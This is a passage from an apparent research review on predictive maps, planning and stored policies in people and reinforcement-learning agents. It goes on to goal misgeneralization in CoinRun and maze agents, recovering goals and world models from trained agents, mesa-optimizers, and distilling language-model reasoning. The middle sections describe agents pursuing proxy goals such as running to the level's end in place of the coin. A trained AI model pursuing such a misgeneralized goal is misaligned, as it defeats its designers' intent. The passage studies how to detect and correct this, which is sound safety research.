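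| Map with enough replay (SR-Dyna) | passes | passes | passes |
| Map with too little replay | passes | fails | fails |
| Values with enough replay (Dyna-Q) | passes | passes | passes |
| Values with too little replay | fails | fails | fails |

The agent that recomputes its map fails the last test because Russek and colleagues assume that the cortex predicts future states and passes these predictions to the striatum, which attaches rewards to them. Under that assumption, the cortex can't use rewards to find the best later action, so it has to base its predictions on the usual one. But this agent can't explain the picture experiment on its own. Nobody made choices in that experiment, so the old policy was never out of date, and the agent should have handled swapped links just as well as swapped rewards.

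SR-Dyna fits both of the 2017 experiments if people had time for only some of the replay they needed. It also predicts that shortening people's rest periods, or giving them a distracting task during the breaks, should hurt their performance after transition and policy changes but leave reward revaluation intact. Nobody had tested this when Russek and colleagues proposed it. If people were using replay to update values instead of a map, reward revaluation should get worse too. Hurrying people when they choose should hurt those who plan at that point more than those whose maps are already up to date. The slow responses after link swaps suggest that people in the picture experiment did at least some of the computation when they chose.

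### Memories instead of a map

Giallanza and colleagues reproduced the gap in the picture experiment with a model that has no stored table of predicted visits. The model stores each event as a separate memory of the picture, its reward and a context, and never overwrites old memories. The context is a running blend of recent pictures, weighted toward the latest.

To evaluate a starting picture, the model retrieves a memory that resembles the picture and the current context, adds the remembered reward to a total, updates the context with what it retrieved, and repeats. This is a kind of planning, since the model works through the sequence step by step, but the memories it retrieves may be out of date.

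Suppose the links have swapped and the model, starting from picture 1, has recalled picture 3. In its old memories, picture 5 follows picture 3 in a context that includes picture 1. In its new memories, picture 6 follows picture 3, but the context doesn't include picture 1 because relearning began in the middle of the sequence. Since the model has just come from picture 1, it is more likely to retrieve an old memory, which gives the wrong next picture. When only the rewards swap, the pictures come in the same order in both sets of memories, so an old memory still gives the right next picture.

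Over 58 simulated runs, the model's preferences changed by 0.52 after reward swaps, the same as people's, and by 0.34 after link swaps, compared with 0.45 for people. The model therefore reproduces people's smaller change after link swaps but exaggerates the difference between the two conditions. Giallanza and colleagues simulated only these two kinds of change, so it is unclear whether the model would also fail at policy revaluation, as people did in the castle.

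The model still stores long-range information, because each context links a picture to those that came two steps before. But it spreads that information over many separate memories and keeps the old ones. If the original links came back, someone with intact memories could recover quickly, while someone with a single overwritten map would have to relearn them. Giallanza and colleagues note that people and animals do recover quickly in experiments where an association disappears for a while and then returns.

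### When people rely on the map and when they plan

Kahn and Daw (2025), in *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, designed a treasure-hunting game that reveals something about a person's method on every round. It can therefore show whether people change their method as circumstances change, which a test that gives one answer per person can't. On each of 200 rounds, 100 participants sailed to one of two islands and then chose one of its two boats, which might or might not carry treasure. Between rounds, one of the four boats, chosen at random, came to the participant's home island and revealed whether it had treasure. Because the participant hadn't sailed anywhere, this visit couldn't directly train a stored value for either island. It could affect the next choice of island only if the participant knew which island the boat belonged to.

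A planner values an island by its better boat, so treasure on a visiting boat should matter mainly when the other boat at that island has recently been empty. Someone with a predictive map values an island by the boat they usually take there, so the treasure should matter mainly when they chose the visiting boat last time. Kahn and Daw found both patterns, so people were using both methods. After accounting for the two patterns, they found no further effect of the visiting boat.

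The chances of finding treasure changed 21 times during the game, in ways that were either congruent or incongruent with a map learned earlier. At the start, the boats at island A had chances of 0.15 and 0.85, and those at island B had 0.325 and 0.675. In a congruent change, the two better boats exchanged chances, and so did the two worse ones. Island B was now best, but the better boat at each island was still the same, so the earlier map gave the right answer. In one kind of incongruent change, the two boats at each island exchanged chances. Island A was still best, but a map based on the old choices would value A at 0.15 and B at 0.325, and so would wrongly favour B.

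Kahn and Daw estimated how much weight people gave to the map relative to planning. The weight was 0.60 after congruent changes and 0.34 after incongruent ones, and 93 of the 100 participants showed a difference in that direction. People planned more when their stored predictions weren't working. Both weights are well above the 13% implied by the picture experiment, which may be because people had more reason to store predictions when they played 200 rounds of the same game.

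It is unclear what prompts the shift. After an incongruent change, people chose different boats than their map predicted, and they lost treasure if they trusted the map. Either could have prompted the shift, and Kahn and Daw's design doesn't separate the two.

### One calculation that covers both

People might not need two systems at all. Linear reinforcement learning, the proposal by Piray and Daw that stores a map under a default policy, can behave like a map or like a planner depending on a single number, λ. As Kahn and Daw write it out, with some symbols changed here, the calculation is

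exp(v/λ) = D P_end exp(r_end/λ), where D = [diag(exp(−r/λ)) − P]⁻¹

The list v holds the values of all the states before the end, r holds those states' rewards, and r_end holds the rewards at the outcomes. Under the default policy, P gives the probabilities of moving between the earlier states, and P_end gives the probabilities of moving from each of them directly to each outcome. "diag" places a list of numbers along the diagonal of a matrix. If the earlier states have no rewards, D becomes (I − P)⁻¹, the successor representation for the default policy with no discounting.

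In the boat game, an island's value is λ times the logarithm of a weighted average of exp(r/λ) over its boats, where each boat's weight is how often the default policy chooses it. Suppose that after the incongruent change above, the default policy still picks the formerly better boat 90% of the time. With λ = 10, island A is worth 0.22 and island B 0.36, close to the plain averages that a map would give, so the person wrongly sails to B. With λ = 0.1, the exponentials make the good boat that the person rarely takes count for much more in the average. Island A is now worth 0.62 and island B 0.47, so the person correctly sails to A, using the same stored map.

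With a small λ, brain cells would have to represent very large numbers precisely, which might take more spikes or more time. This is a reason not to plan all the time. For example, a boat with a treasure chance of 0.85 contributes exp(8.5), or about 4,900, when λ is 0.1, and about 8 × 10³⁶ when λ is 0.01. When Kahn and Daw fitted this model to their participants, λ was lower after incongruent changes than after congruent ones, the same shift towards planning. Their game can't distinguish one adjustable system from two separate ones, but they suggest that brain recordings might.

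Linear reinforcement learning can also fit the castle results, but only if λ is fairly large or the default policy leans towards the choices people had practised. With a random default policy and a small λ, policy revaluation would be as easy as reward revaluation.

### How exploration shapes the map

As in the decision tree, how well a map works should depend on how the learner behaved while building it. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, looked for this effect in simulations of latent learning, in which an animal explores a maze without rewards and later learns faster when a reward appears. In older studies, rats whose trials had always ended at the future reward site learned fastest, followed by rats that had wandered freely for the same amount of time, and then by rats with no experience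 of the maze.

The simulated agents learned successor features with neural networks. After 50 trials without reward and then up to 50 with it, agents whose exploration had ended at the future reward site learned to reach it faster than those that had explored at random, ended elsewhere or not explored at all. Menezes and colleagues attribute the difference to the maps, which had developed a different structure in each group.

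One modelling choice may have contributed. Because experimenters briefly confined the rats at the end point of a trial, the researchers had every group of agents except the free explorers replay extra steps from that point to itself. These steps add predicted visits to the place where the reward would appear. The simulations also measure how fast agents learn once a reward arrives, whereas the tests on people allow no practice from the starting point.

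The effect of a map also depends on which part of an agent uses it. *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* reports simulations in which a reward and a punishment swapped places. Agents adapted most easily when the critic used a successor representation and the actor received only a code for the agent's current location. When the actor and critic exchanged these inputs, 148 of 500 runs reached the step limit before the agent had reached the new reward 20 times, compared with five or fewer for every other combination. A map built from old behaviour seems to do more harm when the agent uses it directly to choose actions.

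### A larger study with a different pattern

Musial and colleagues gave an extended version of the castle task to 520 people, half of them high-risk drinkers, to test whether heavy drinkers rely more on a predictive map. Participants moved through ten states, collecting drinks in a virtual bar or hidden cash in a virtual apartment. They had 24 learning trials, nine relearning trials that began partway along the route, and five test choices without feedback.

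As in 2017, people coped much better with changed rewards than with changed links, and their odds of switching correctly were about 25 times as high after reward revaluation as after transition revaluation. But policy revaluation no longer resembled transition revaluation. People did about as well with it as with reward revaluation, and their odds of switching correctly were almost 20 times as high as after transition revaluation. The pattern of response times also reversed, with people answering faster after transition revaluation (about 552 milliseconds) than after the other kinds (about 600 to 616 milliseconds).

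Based on the castle experiment, we would expect this result from a planner who relearns links slowly, and Musial and colleagues can't exclude that explanation. They favour a random-policy map, which passed the same test in the decision tree. In their task, participants had to take each of the four routes once during the first four learning trials, which could have produced a map that treats all the routes as equally likely. In the castle experiment, people's own choices shaped most of what they experienced.

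The evidence for the random-policy map is suggestive. A version of the map that tracks only visits to important states, combined with some use of stored values, fitted the choices slightly better than a slow-links planner combined with stored values (average scores of 125.8 and 130.9, where lower is better). People also responded quickly after link changes, which counts against planning because a planner should have had at least as much to work out there as elsewhere. However, Musial and colleagues thought of the random-policy map only after the explanations they had planned to test had failed, and they had to assume that people stopped updating the map during learning.

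People also seem unlikely to learn such a map through ordinary temporal-difference learning after taking each route only once. Musial and colleagues suggest that people may begin by planning with single transitions and then convert what they know into a map, so that later choices require less computation. If so, people distill planning into a predictive map within a couple of dozen trials. Musial and colleagues also mention other ways to learn the map quickly, including a form of learning in the hippocampus that links all the events of the past few seconds.

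High-risk drinkers did not rely on the predictive map more than other participants did. In the bar, both groups used it somewhat less than in the apartment and seemed to rely on stored values instead.

The two studies also differ in their evidence for planning. In the 2017 study, people adapted considerably to link changes, whereas the low-risk drinkers in the apartment task switched no more often after a link change than in the control condition, where switching was a mistake. This is hard to reconcile with SR-Dyna, because even moderate replay should have helped some of them. Musial and colleagues suggest that planning through ten states may have taken too much effort. Their participants also got no feedback during the test, so they never found out that their predictions were wrong, whereas Kahn and Daw's participants kept playing and could notice when they lost treasure.

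More relearning trials could help determine what people had stored. Someone who learns links slowly should get better at transition revaluation with extra practice in the later states, while someone relying on a stored map should not.

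## CoinRun and the search for a trained agent's goal

Researchers who study people have to infer from their choices what they have stored. With an artificial agent, researchers can read the stored policy and the stored values separately and check whether the two point to the same goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with an agent that played the video game CoinRun. They found that its policy and values pointed to different goals.

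In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. The only reward is 10, for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method. The agent sees only the screen, has no model of the game and never searches. It learned its policy entirely from reward, not by distilling a planner.

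During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, where an agent keeps its abilities in new surroundings but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

An agent that could not act competently in unfamiliar levels would have a different problem. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues assess whether an agent's path more likely came from a system pursuing a reward or a device following arbitrary rules. In their test on a small grid, a path that led reliably to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with 7% for the path of a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved.

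### The critic stops at the wall and the actor doesn't

Langosco and colleagues recorded the critic's value for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The coin made no discernible difference to the values, which were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere because the critic had learned to assign high value to the end wall.

They then made the end wall permeable. In a typical run, the critic's value peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back. But the actor kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor had learned to go right and the critic to value being at the wall, but neither had learned to get the coin.

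An actor can end up with a different goal from the critic that trains it, probably because it learns from the critic only which actions are better than others. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the coin is a few steps to the right. The square next to the coin is worth 10, and the squares before it are worth 9, 8.1 and 7.29. From the square worth 8.1, a step right leads to 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which matches the square's value. A step left leads to 0.9 × 7.29 ≈ 6.56, which is 1.54 lower, so training makes the actor less likely to go left. It learns much the same thing all along the level. Since every successful run ended at the coin, the actor was never trained on what to do beyond the wall, and "go right" fits everything it learned.

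Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could therefore pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values. Someone who inspected only the critic would miss the problem.

Other critics do track the object that matters. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained a PPO agent on Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which the player needs an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond. They added or removed the diamond and the pickaxe while keeping the rest of the scene fixed. In 95.6% of scenes, the critic gave its highest value to the version with both. Crafter generates a new map for every episode, so the agent can't rely on a diamond always being in the same place, as the CoinRun agent could with the coin.

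In Crafter, the actor's behaviour also roughly matched the critic's values. The agent ended 69% of episodes by walking into lava, which stops the game without a penalty. Just before it did so, the critic's value was negative 72% of the time. Food, water or energy had almost always run low by then, so the agent was about to lose health and be penalized for it. Training with a penalty of 2 for dying stopped this behaviour.

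### Moving some of the coins

Goal misgeneralization in CoinRun became much less common when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, and it fell further when they did so in more levels. Even a few levels in which the coin is not at the end can teach the agent to pursue the coin rather than the end of the level.

A little variety doesn't always help this much. In a maze game, the same researchers trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner, then let the cheese appear anywhere within a larger and larger region around that corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. Going to the corner remained a good way to start looking, so training only weakly discouraged it.

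*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar case in which the agent had seen the evidence it needed. The agent received a reward of 1 for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. Shields protected it from monsters but earned no reward. It trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always around. In 200-step tests, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. An agent that trained on 100-step episodes, and so had experienced a world without monsters, mostly went for the apples.

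*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes choosing training levels to minimize the agent's largest regret, where regret is the gap between its reward and the best possible. Suppose the coin is away from the wall in one level out of 1,000, and the agent always misses it there. This lowers its average reward by only 0.01, so training that maximizes the average may do little to correct it. But the agent's regret in that level is the full 10, so training that minimizes the largest regret must correct it. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest expected regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than random variation, though they didn't always find a policy that achieved the minimum.

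Both approaches need training levels in which the candidate goals differ. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to repair the agent without rewards from the new levels. Their proprietary method compared images from 50 new levels with the old training data and produced two hypotheses, that the reward was for getting the coin or for reaching the right-hand end. A person chose between them by looking at one image for each. The agent then trained on the new levels, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

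It then got the coin in 71.7% of levels. The standard agent got it in 59.1%, but this figure is misleading because an agent can run into the coin by accident, and a simple rule that always moves right got 55.5%. Even after the correct reward was identified, the policy still needed 100,000 steps of training on it.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert when the agent was uncertain. It rarely asked for help when it reached a coin in the middle of a level. It asked most often at the far wall, after it had missed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better than asking when uncertain.

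To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers on the new levels to decide when the expert should take over. The helper given the screen called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The helper given only the agent's internal features called the expert less often with a coin in view (6.1%) than without one (13.4%), and seemed to respond to ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent doesn't represent the coin at all. Their evidence is indirect, and when Langosco and colleagues mapped which parts of the screen affected their critic's value, the map included both the coin and the wall. But if Trinh and colleagues are right, the agent has no internal signal for the coin that anyone could use to redirect it.

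### Editing the target inside a maze policy

The maze agents do have such a signal. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a policy that Langosco and colleagues had trained on mazes where the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the policy sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

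Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The policy reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Using three distances, such as the distance from the split to the cheese, the researchers could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the policy would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for the length of the path, so seeing the cheese nearby seems to draw the policy towards it.

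About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. Each of these 11 is a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like the maze, with high values near the cheese. The researchers replaced their activations with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. This changed the most likely move at the split in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes.

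They then edited one channel by hand, setting a single one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a large positive value. This often made the agent walk to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. The edit worked best for places near the usual route to the top right corner. To measure its effect, they averaged the probability of each step along the direct path to the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

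Mini and colleagues also made the policy much less likely to go for the cheese by changing the network's activations. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, took the difference in activations, and subtracted it while the policy was running. Adding the difference had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the policy to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the policy away.

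So some policies can contain a movable goal. A neural network has to compute its moves from what it sees, and if it does this by first locating a target, someone can move the target without retraining the network. The policy in the decision tree had no target to move because it was just a list of moves.

However, these edits arguably change the network's information about where the cheese is, not its goal. If someone moves a shop on a driver's map, she drives somewhere else but still wants to reach the same shop. The disposition to approach whatever the 11 channels mark is in the later layers, which the researchers didn't edit. They could send the policy to a new square, but they couldn't use this method to make it avoid monsters or collect keys, because nothing in its training would have taught it to do so. The edits that Bush and colleagues made to a Sokoban agent's plan have a similar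 limit, although some of them helped the agent solve levels it normally failed.

### Recovering a reward from a policy

Inspecting a network is laborious, and it would be easier to work out an agent's goal from its policy alone. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which rewards are consistent with a given policy, assuming that the policy is optimal, that the observer knows the transition model, and that rewards depend only on the state. A list of rewards r fits if, for every action a,

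(P − Pₐ) M r ≥ 0

in every state. P gives the next-state probabilities under the policy, Pₐ gives them for action a, and M is the predictive map for the policy. Since Mr is the list of state values, the condition means that the policy's own action leads to states worth at least as much, on average, as any alternative does.

Many reward functions satisfy this condition. If r is zero everywhere, both sides are zero and every policy is optimal. In the CoinRun training levels, running right is optimal whether the reward is for getting the coin, touching the wall or being as far right as possible.

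Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh distinguished two sources of this ambiguity in 2016, as Langosco and colleagues explain. Some rewards, such as r and 2r, have the same optimal behaviour in every world, so no observation can separate them. Others, such as rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the wall, have different optimal behaviour in some worlds, but not in those the observer has seen. Moving the coin separates these two, and making the wall permeable separates "touch the wall" from "go right".

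Amin and Singh showed that an observer who can choose the transitions freely can remove the second source of ambiguity. But they assume that the agent acts optimally in each new world, which an agent with a stored policy doesn't do. When the exits in the decision tree swapped, the agent with the stored policy still went to state 3 and made its old move there, which now led to outcome 4, worth nothing. An observer who assumed that the agent had planned again would conclude that it liked outcome 4 best.

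Watching an agent in many new situations can still reveal consistent preferences. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, then offered them every pair from a set of 24 objects, some with new colours or shapes. For each agent, they gave every object a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts the log odds of choosing one object over the other, as value differences do under the softmax rule. In 89.7% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

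Most of these agents had trained on one object and then on another. They continued to favour features of the first object even when those features no longer earned any reward, so an observer who knew only the latest reward would have misjudged their preferences. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but in an earlier test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which features an agent picks up on evidently depends on details of the training.

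### Recovering a world model

An observer who already knows the agent's goals can infer the transition model from the policy instead. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove this for agents that can achieve many goals and take a goal as an input, such as a goal vector or an instruction in a prompt. Their method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals and see which it pursues.

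The recycling robot has a 70% chance of still having some charge after a search on a low battery. We can ask it to arrange either that the battery survives at most k out of 100 such searches or that it survives more than k, with its first action showing which option it has chosen. A competent robot should choose "more than k" when k is well below 70 and "at most k" when k is well above 70, so we can read the probability from the value of k at which it switches.

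The proof has several conditions. The world must have a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent must see the full state and be able to get from any state to any other. For every goal made of up to n steps in sequence, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The error in a recovered probability P is then at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

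For the robot, with P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07. The error shrinks as the agent learns to pursue longer goals, even if it often fails at them. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover anything about the transitions from the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. The theorem also doesn't cover the CoinRun agent, which learned a single task and takes no goal as input.

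Stored values can reveal a world model too. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, treat the values as known and solve for the transitions:

Q(s,a,g) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [r(s′,g) + γV(s′,g)]

Here g is the goal, and the observer knows the reward and policy for each goal. Suppose an action can lead to three states, for which the bracket equals 10, 4 and 0, and the action value is 6. That value is consistent with probabilities of 0.6 for the first state and 0.4 for the third, but also with 1/3 for the first and 2/3 for the second. If the bracket for a second goal equals 0, 10 and 5, the action value for that goal would be 2 in the first case and about 6.7 in the second, so the observer can use its stored value to tell the two cases apart.

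Each extra goal adds an equation. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite world with random outcomes, exact values for as many goals as there are states are enough, provided the goals differ enough to make the equations independent. If every action has a certain outcome, one goal is enough as long as no two states have the same value, because the observer can look for the state that matches. A plain maze with a reward at the exit often fails this condition because squares equally far from the exit have the same value. In continuous worlds with random outcomes, the guarantees require goals that cover a whole region.

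In practice, fewer goals often worked. Letcher and colleagues recovered nearly perfect models of a four-room grid using one goal when moves were certain, four when wind sometimes blew the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. They also extracted a world model from an agent that had learned to move a simulated arm to four positions, then trained new policies entirely inside that model. These policies were nearly optimal at reaching particular speeds, a goal the original agent had never been given.

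The original agent's values therefore contained enough information to pursue a new goal, but the agent had no procedure for using that information. The new policies came from further training. Recovering a model also does not show that an agent plans with it, and if the world changed, the recovered model would describe the world as it was before the change.

### Where is the goal?

Researchers disagree about where to look for a trained agent's goal, partly because they have different kinds of agent in mind. Beren Millidge distinguishes two kinds of optimization in *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization* (2022). A direct optimizer, such as a tree search, plans when it meets a situation, while an amortized optimizer acts on what it has learned from many solved examples.

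Millidge argues that designers of an unbounded direct optimizer need to get only the reward function right. An amortized agent repeats and generalizes behaviour that earned reward, so its training data matters as well. CoinRun supports this claim about training data, since moving 2% of the coins changed what the agent pursued while the reward stayed the same. The claim about direct optimizers applies less well to real planners. AlphaZero's search in the altered mazes had the correct layout and goal, yet stale values from its network kept it on the old route. Millidge notes that most practical systems are hybrids of this kind, and expects advanced AI to be one too.

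Alex Turner, who supervised the work on the maze policy, discusses agents without a planner in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He argues that training by reward doesn't generally produce such agents, because reward shapes how the network computes without becoming the agent's goal. In 2023 he added that his argument applies to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO.

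CoinRun is only weak evidence for Turner's claim, because the agent that ran past the coin missed the reward but also failed the task. An agent that Shah and colleagues tested is more informative because it could observe its own reward. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following the partner despite repeated penalties, so it was seeking neither the reward nor the correct order.

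One objection to Turner is that a model-free method can train a network that plans internally, and such a network might well plan for reward. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had raised the more general possibility of mesa-optimizers in 2019. By their definition, a mesa-optimizer must use an objective represented inside it to score possible outputs or plans. That objective might differ from the reward, in which case it would be the natural candidate for the agent's goal.

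None of the agents in this section clearly fits that definition. Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization and goals can misgeneralize without it. The maze policy represents where the cheese is, but Mini and colleagues did not find that it searches over routes or scores them. Shah and colleagues define a goal by behaviour and don't require the agent to represent it internally. The Sokoban agents come closer because they build and revise plans. Millidge thought internal search would be difficult for networks with a fixed amount of computation and no recurrence. His claim doesn't cover the Sokoban networks, which are recurrent, but the look-ahead in Leela's network takes place within a single evaluation.

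Steven Byrnes's account, which is based on the brain, places an agent's goals in a learned value function. In his model, a planner considers possible thoughts and actions, a value function trained by reward scores them, and the agent acts on those that score well. The agent wants whatever the value function scores highly, whether or not that still earns reward. This describes AlphaZero in the altered mazes fairly well, since its search followed its outdated values.

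After training, the CoinRun agent did not use its value function, the critic. It chose its moves with the actor and ran through the wall. If it had chosen them by looking one step ahead with the critic, it would probably have stopped there.

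## Language models trained on their own reasoning

The CoinRun agent had no input for a goal, so researchers had to infer one from its behaviour. A language model can take its goal from an instruction in its prompt, which anyone with access can read and edit. It can also write out its reasoning before it answers. Developers often train a model on the resulting answers, which is a form of distillation similar to training a game-playing policy on moves chosen by planning.

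For a language model, the state is the text so far, and an action is the next word or the next step of a solution. The model's policy is the probability it gives to each possible next word. Training the model on answers it reached by long reasoning makes the words in those answers more likely, so the model stores action propensities. Written reasoning is slow computation at the moment of choice, and a fast answer can replace it later. It isn't always planning in the strict sense, because the model may not be comparing the consequences of alternatives.

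A second model usually learns the values. A verifier scores finished solutions, and a process reward model scores unfinished ones step by step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes one way to get training labels for a process reward model. A language model completes the same partial solution many times, and the label depends on the fraction of completions that reach the right answer. This fraction estimates the state value, V(s), under that language model's policy.

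Suppose a model completes a partial solution ten times, and six completions end in the answer 12, three in 15 and one in 9. If 12 is correct, the partial solution's value is 0.6. If the answer key was wrong and 15 is correct, the value is 0.3, but the stored 0.6 isn't enough to calculate that. A predictive map would keep the shares for all three answers, but process reward models and the other systems described below do not.

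Reasoning-via-Planning comes closer to a predictive map. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), it uses one language model both to propose actions and to predict the states they lead to. However, it makes these predictions during a tree search, so the model serves as a transition model for planning rather than a stored map of long-run outcomes.

### Answers without the reasoning

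In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the reasoning altogether. System 2 and System 1 are psychologists' terms for slow, deliberate thinking and fast, automatic thinking. They had Llama-2-70B-chat answer questions by a slow method and kept the answers that were consistent across several attempts, without checking them against known correct answers. They then deleted the intermediate text and trained the same model to give the answers immediately.

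In one method, the model rephrases a question before answering it. Yu and colleagues tested this on joining the last letters of words, so that "Edgar Bob" gives "rb". The model was right 30.0% of the time when it answered directly and 44.5% when it rephrased first. Distillation trained the model to give its rephrase-first answers directly, which raised its accuracy to 98.0% with only 200 training examples. Training it instead on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way as the distillation data, raised accuracy to 69.5%, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on rephrasing.

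On questions about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, the model scored 56.1% when answering directly, 77.2% with rephrasing and 75.7% after distillation. Training on direct answers worked poorly on this task, so rephrasing did add something useful to distill.

Distillation also worked for a method that rewrites questions to remove misleading hints, such as the user's own opinion, and for one that judges which of two responses is better. The judging method lists criteria, scores both responses on each one and averages the scores. This takes five to six times as much computation as judging directly. The distilled judge produced only four tokens (words or parts of words) and agreed with people more often than the full method did.

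The distilled judge lost some flexibility, though. Suppose response A scores 9 for accuracy and 3 for brevity, and response B scores 5 and 6. A wins with an average of 6 to B's 5.5. If a user cares twice as much about brevity, B wins 5.67 to 5. Like an agent with successor features, the full method can apply the new weights because it computes the separate scores, whereas the distilled judge learned only that A won.

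The method failed on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Yu and colleagues had the model reason step by step and took the most common of ten answers to each problem. They then trained it on 7,461 questions paired with these answers, leaving out the reasoning. The trained model did poorly however they sampled its answers.

Errors in the labels probably don't explain the whole failure, even though only 56.8% of the training answers were correct. In the last-letter task, rephrasing gave the right answer less than half the time, yet training on its unfiltered answers produced 87.5% accuracy. Yu and colleagues suggest that maths problems require a very different kind of reasoning. A model that answers immediately has to do several dependent calculations before its first word, without writing down the intermediate results.

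Later models may be better at relying on their own reasoning. In *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues report that models trained to reason at length can solve hard problems with close to the compute needed for a direct answer, while the performance of ordinary language models collapses when they have to rely on their own reasoning.

### A policy and a value model from one search

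*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distilled tree search into both a policy and a value model. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter language model, proposes several possible next steps for a maths solution, each with a short piece of Python code. The search discards steps whose code doesn't run. When a solution is complete, the search compares its answer with the known one and passes a score of +1 or −1 back to every step on the path. After 16 or more attempts at a problem, each step has an average score, Q.

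The policy then trains on only the two correct solutions with the highest average Q, whereas AlphaZero's policy head learns to match the share of visits that each move received. The trained policy can work without the search, but it still has to write out the reasoning steps.

The value model, called a process preference model, learns from pairs of steps. For each point in a solution, Guan and colleagues pair the steps with the highest Q against those with the lowest, and minimize

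−ln σ(r₊ − r₋), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here r₊ and r₋ are the model's scores for the better and the worse step. Scores of 0.6 and −0.2 give a loss of 0.37, and so do scores of 0.9 and 0.1, because only the difference matters. The model therefore learns which continuation is better, as a softmax policy does, without learning the chance of success from either. (For the final step, the pairs are complete solutions.)

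Guan and colleagues chose this method because Q reliably distinguished good steps from bad ones but was too noisy to copy exactly. A model trained to copy Q did slightly worse, scoring 88.2% instead of 89.4% on the MATH benchmark and 46.7% instead of 50.0% on the AIME 2024 competition, a difference of one problem out of 30.

They repeated the cycle of searching and training four times. The results show how much each part contributed:

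| What solved the problems | MATH | AIME 2024 | Olympiad Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 58.8% | 0.0% | 21.8% |
| First-round policy alone | 69.6% | 3.3% | 34.7% |
| Final policy alone | 78.4% | 26.7% | 47.1% |
| First-round policy, final preference model and search | 87.0% | 43.3% | 61.5% |
| Final policy, final preference model and search | 89.4% | 50.0% | 65.3% |

On MATH, the final policy was 8.8 points better than the first-round policy when each was used alone, but only 2.4 points better when both were used with the final preference model and search. Guan and colleagues conclude that once the policy is reasonably strong, the preference model determines how well the system can do. The policies still mattered indirectly, since the final preference model learned from searches guided by a later policy.

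Search also gave the policy better training data. The original model scored 78.4% on MATH when trained on solutions chosen by search, compared with 72.4% when trained on correct solutions sampled at random from the third-round policy. The answer key defines the goal for both the policy and the preference model, much as the rules for scoring a finished game define it for AlphaZero's policy and value heads. If users wanted the shortest solution instead of any correct one, the stored preferences would need new labels.

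### Moving an instruction into the weights

Developers can also distill the effect of an instruction, a method called context distillation. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) defines it as training a new model to imitate the original without the prompt. It works in three steps:

1. The model answers a set of questions with an instruction c in its prompt.
2. The developers remove c and keep the questions and answers.
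3. They train the model to give the same answers to the questions alone.

For a question x, training on the original model's answers minimizes

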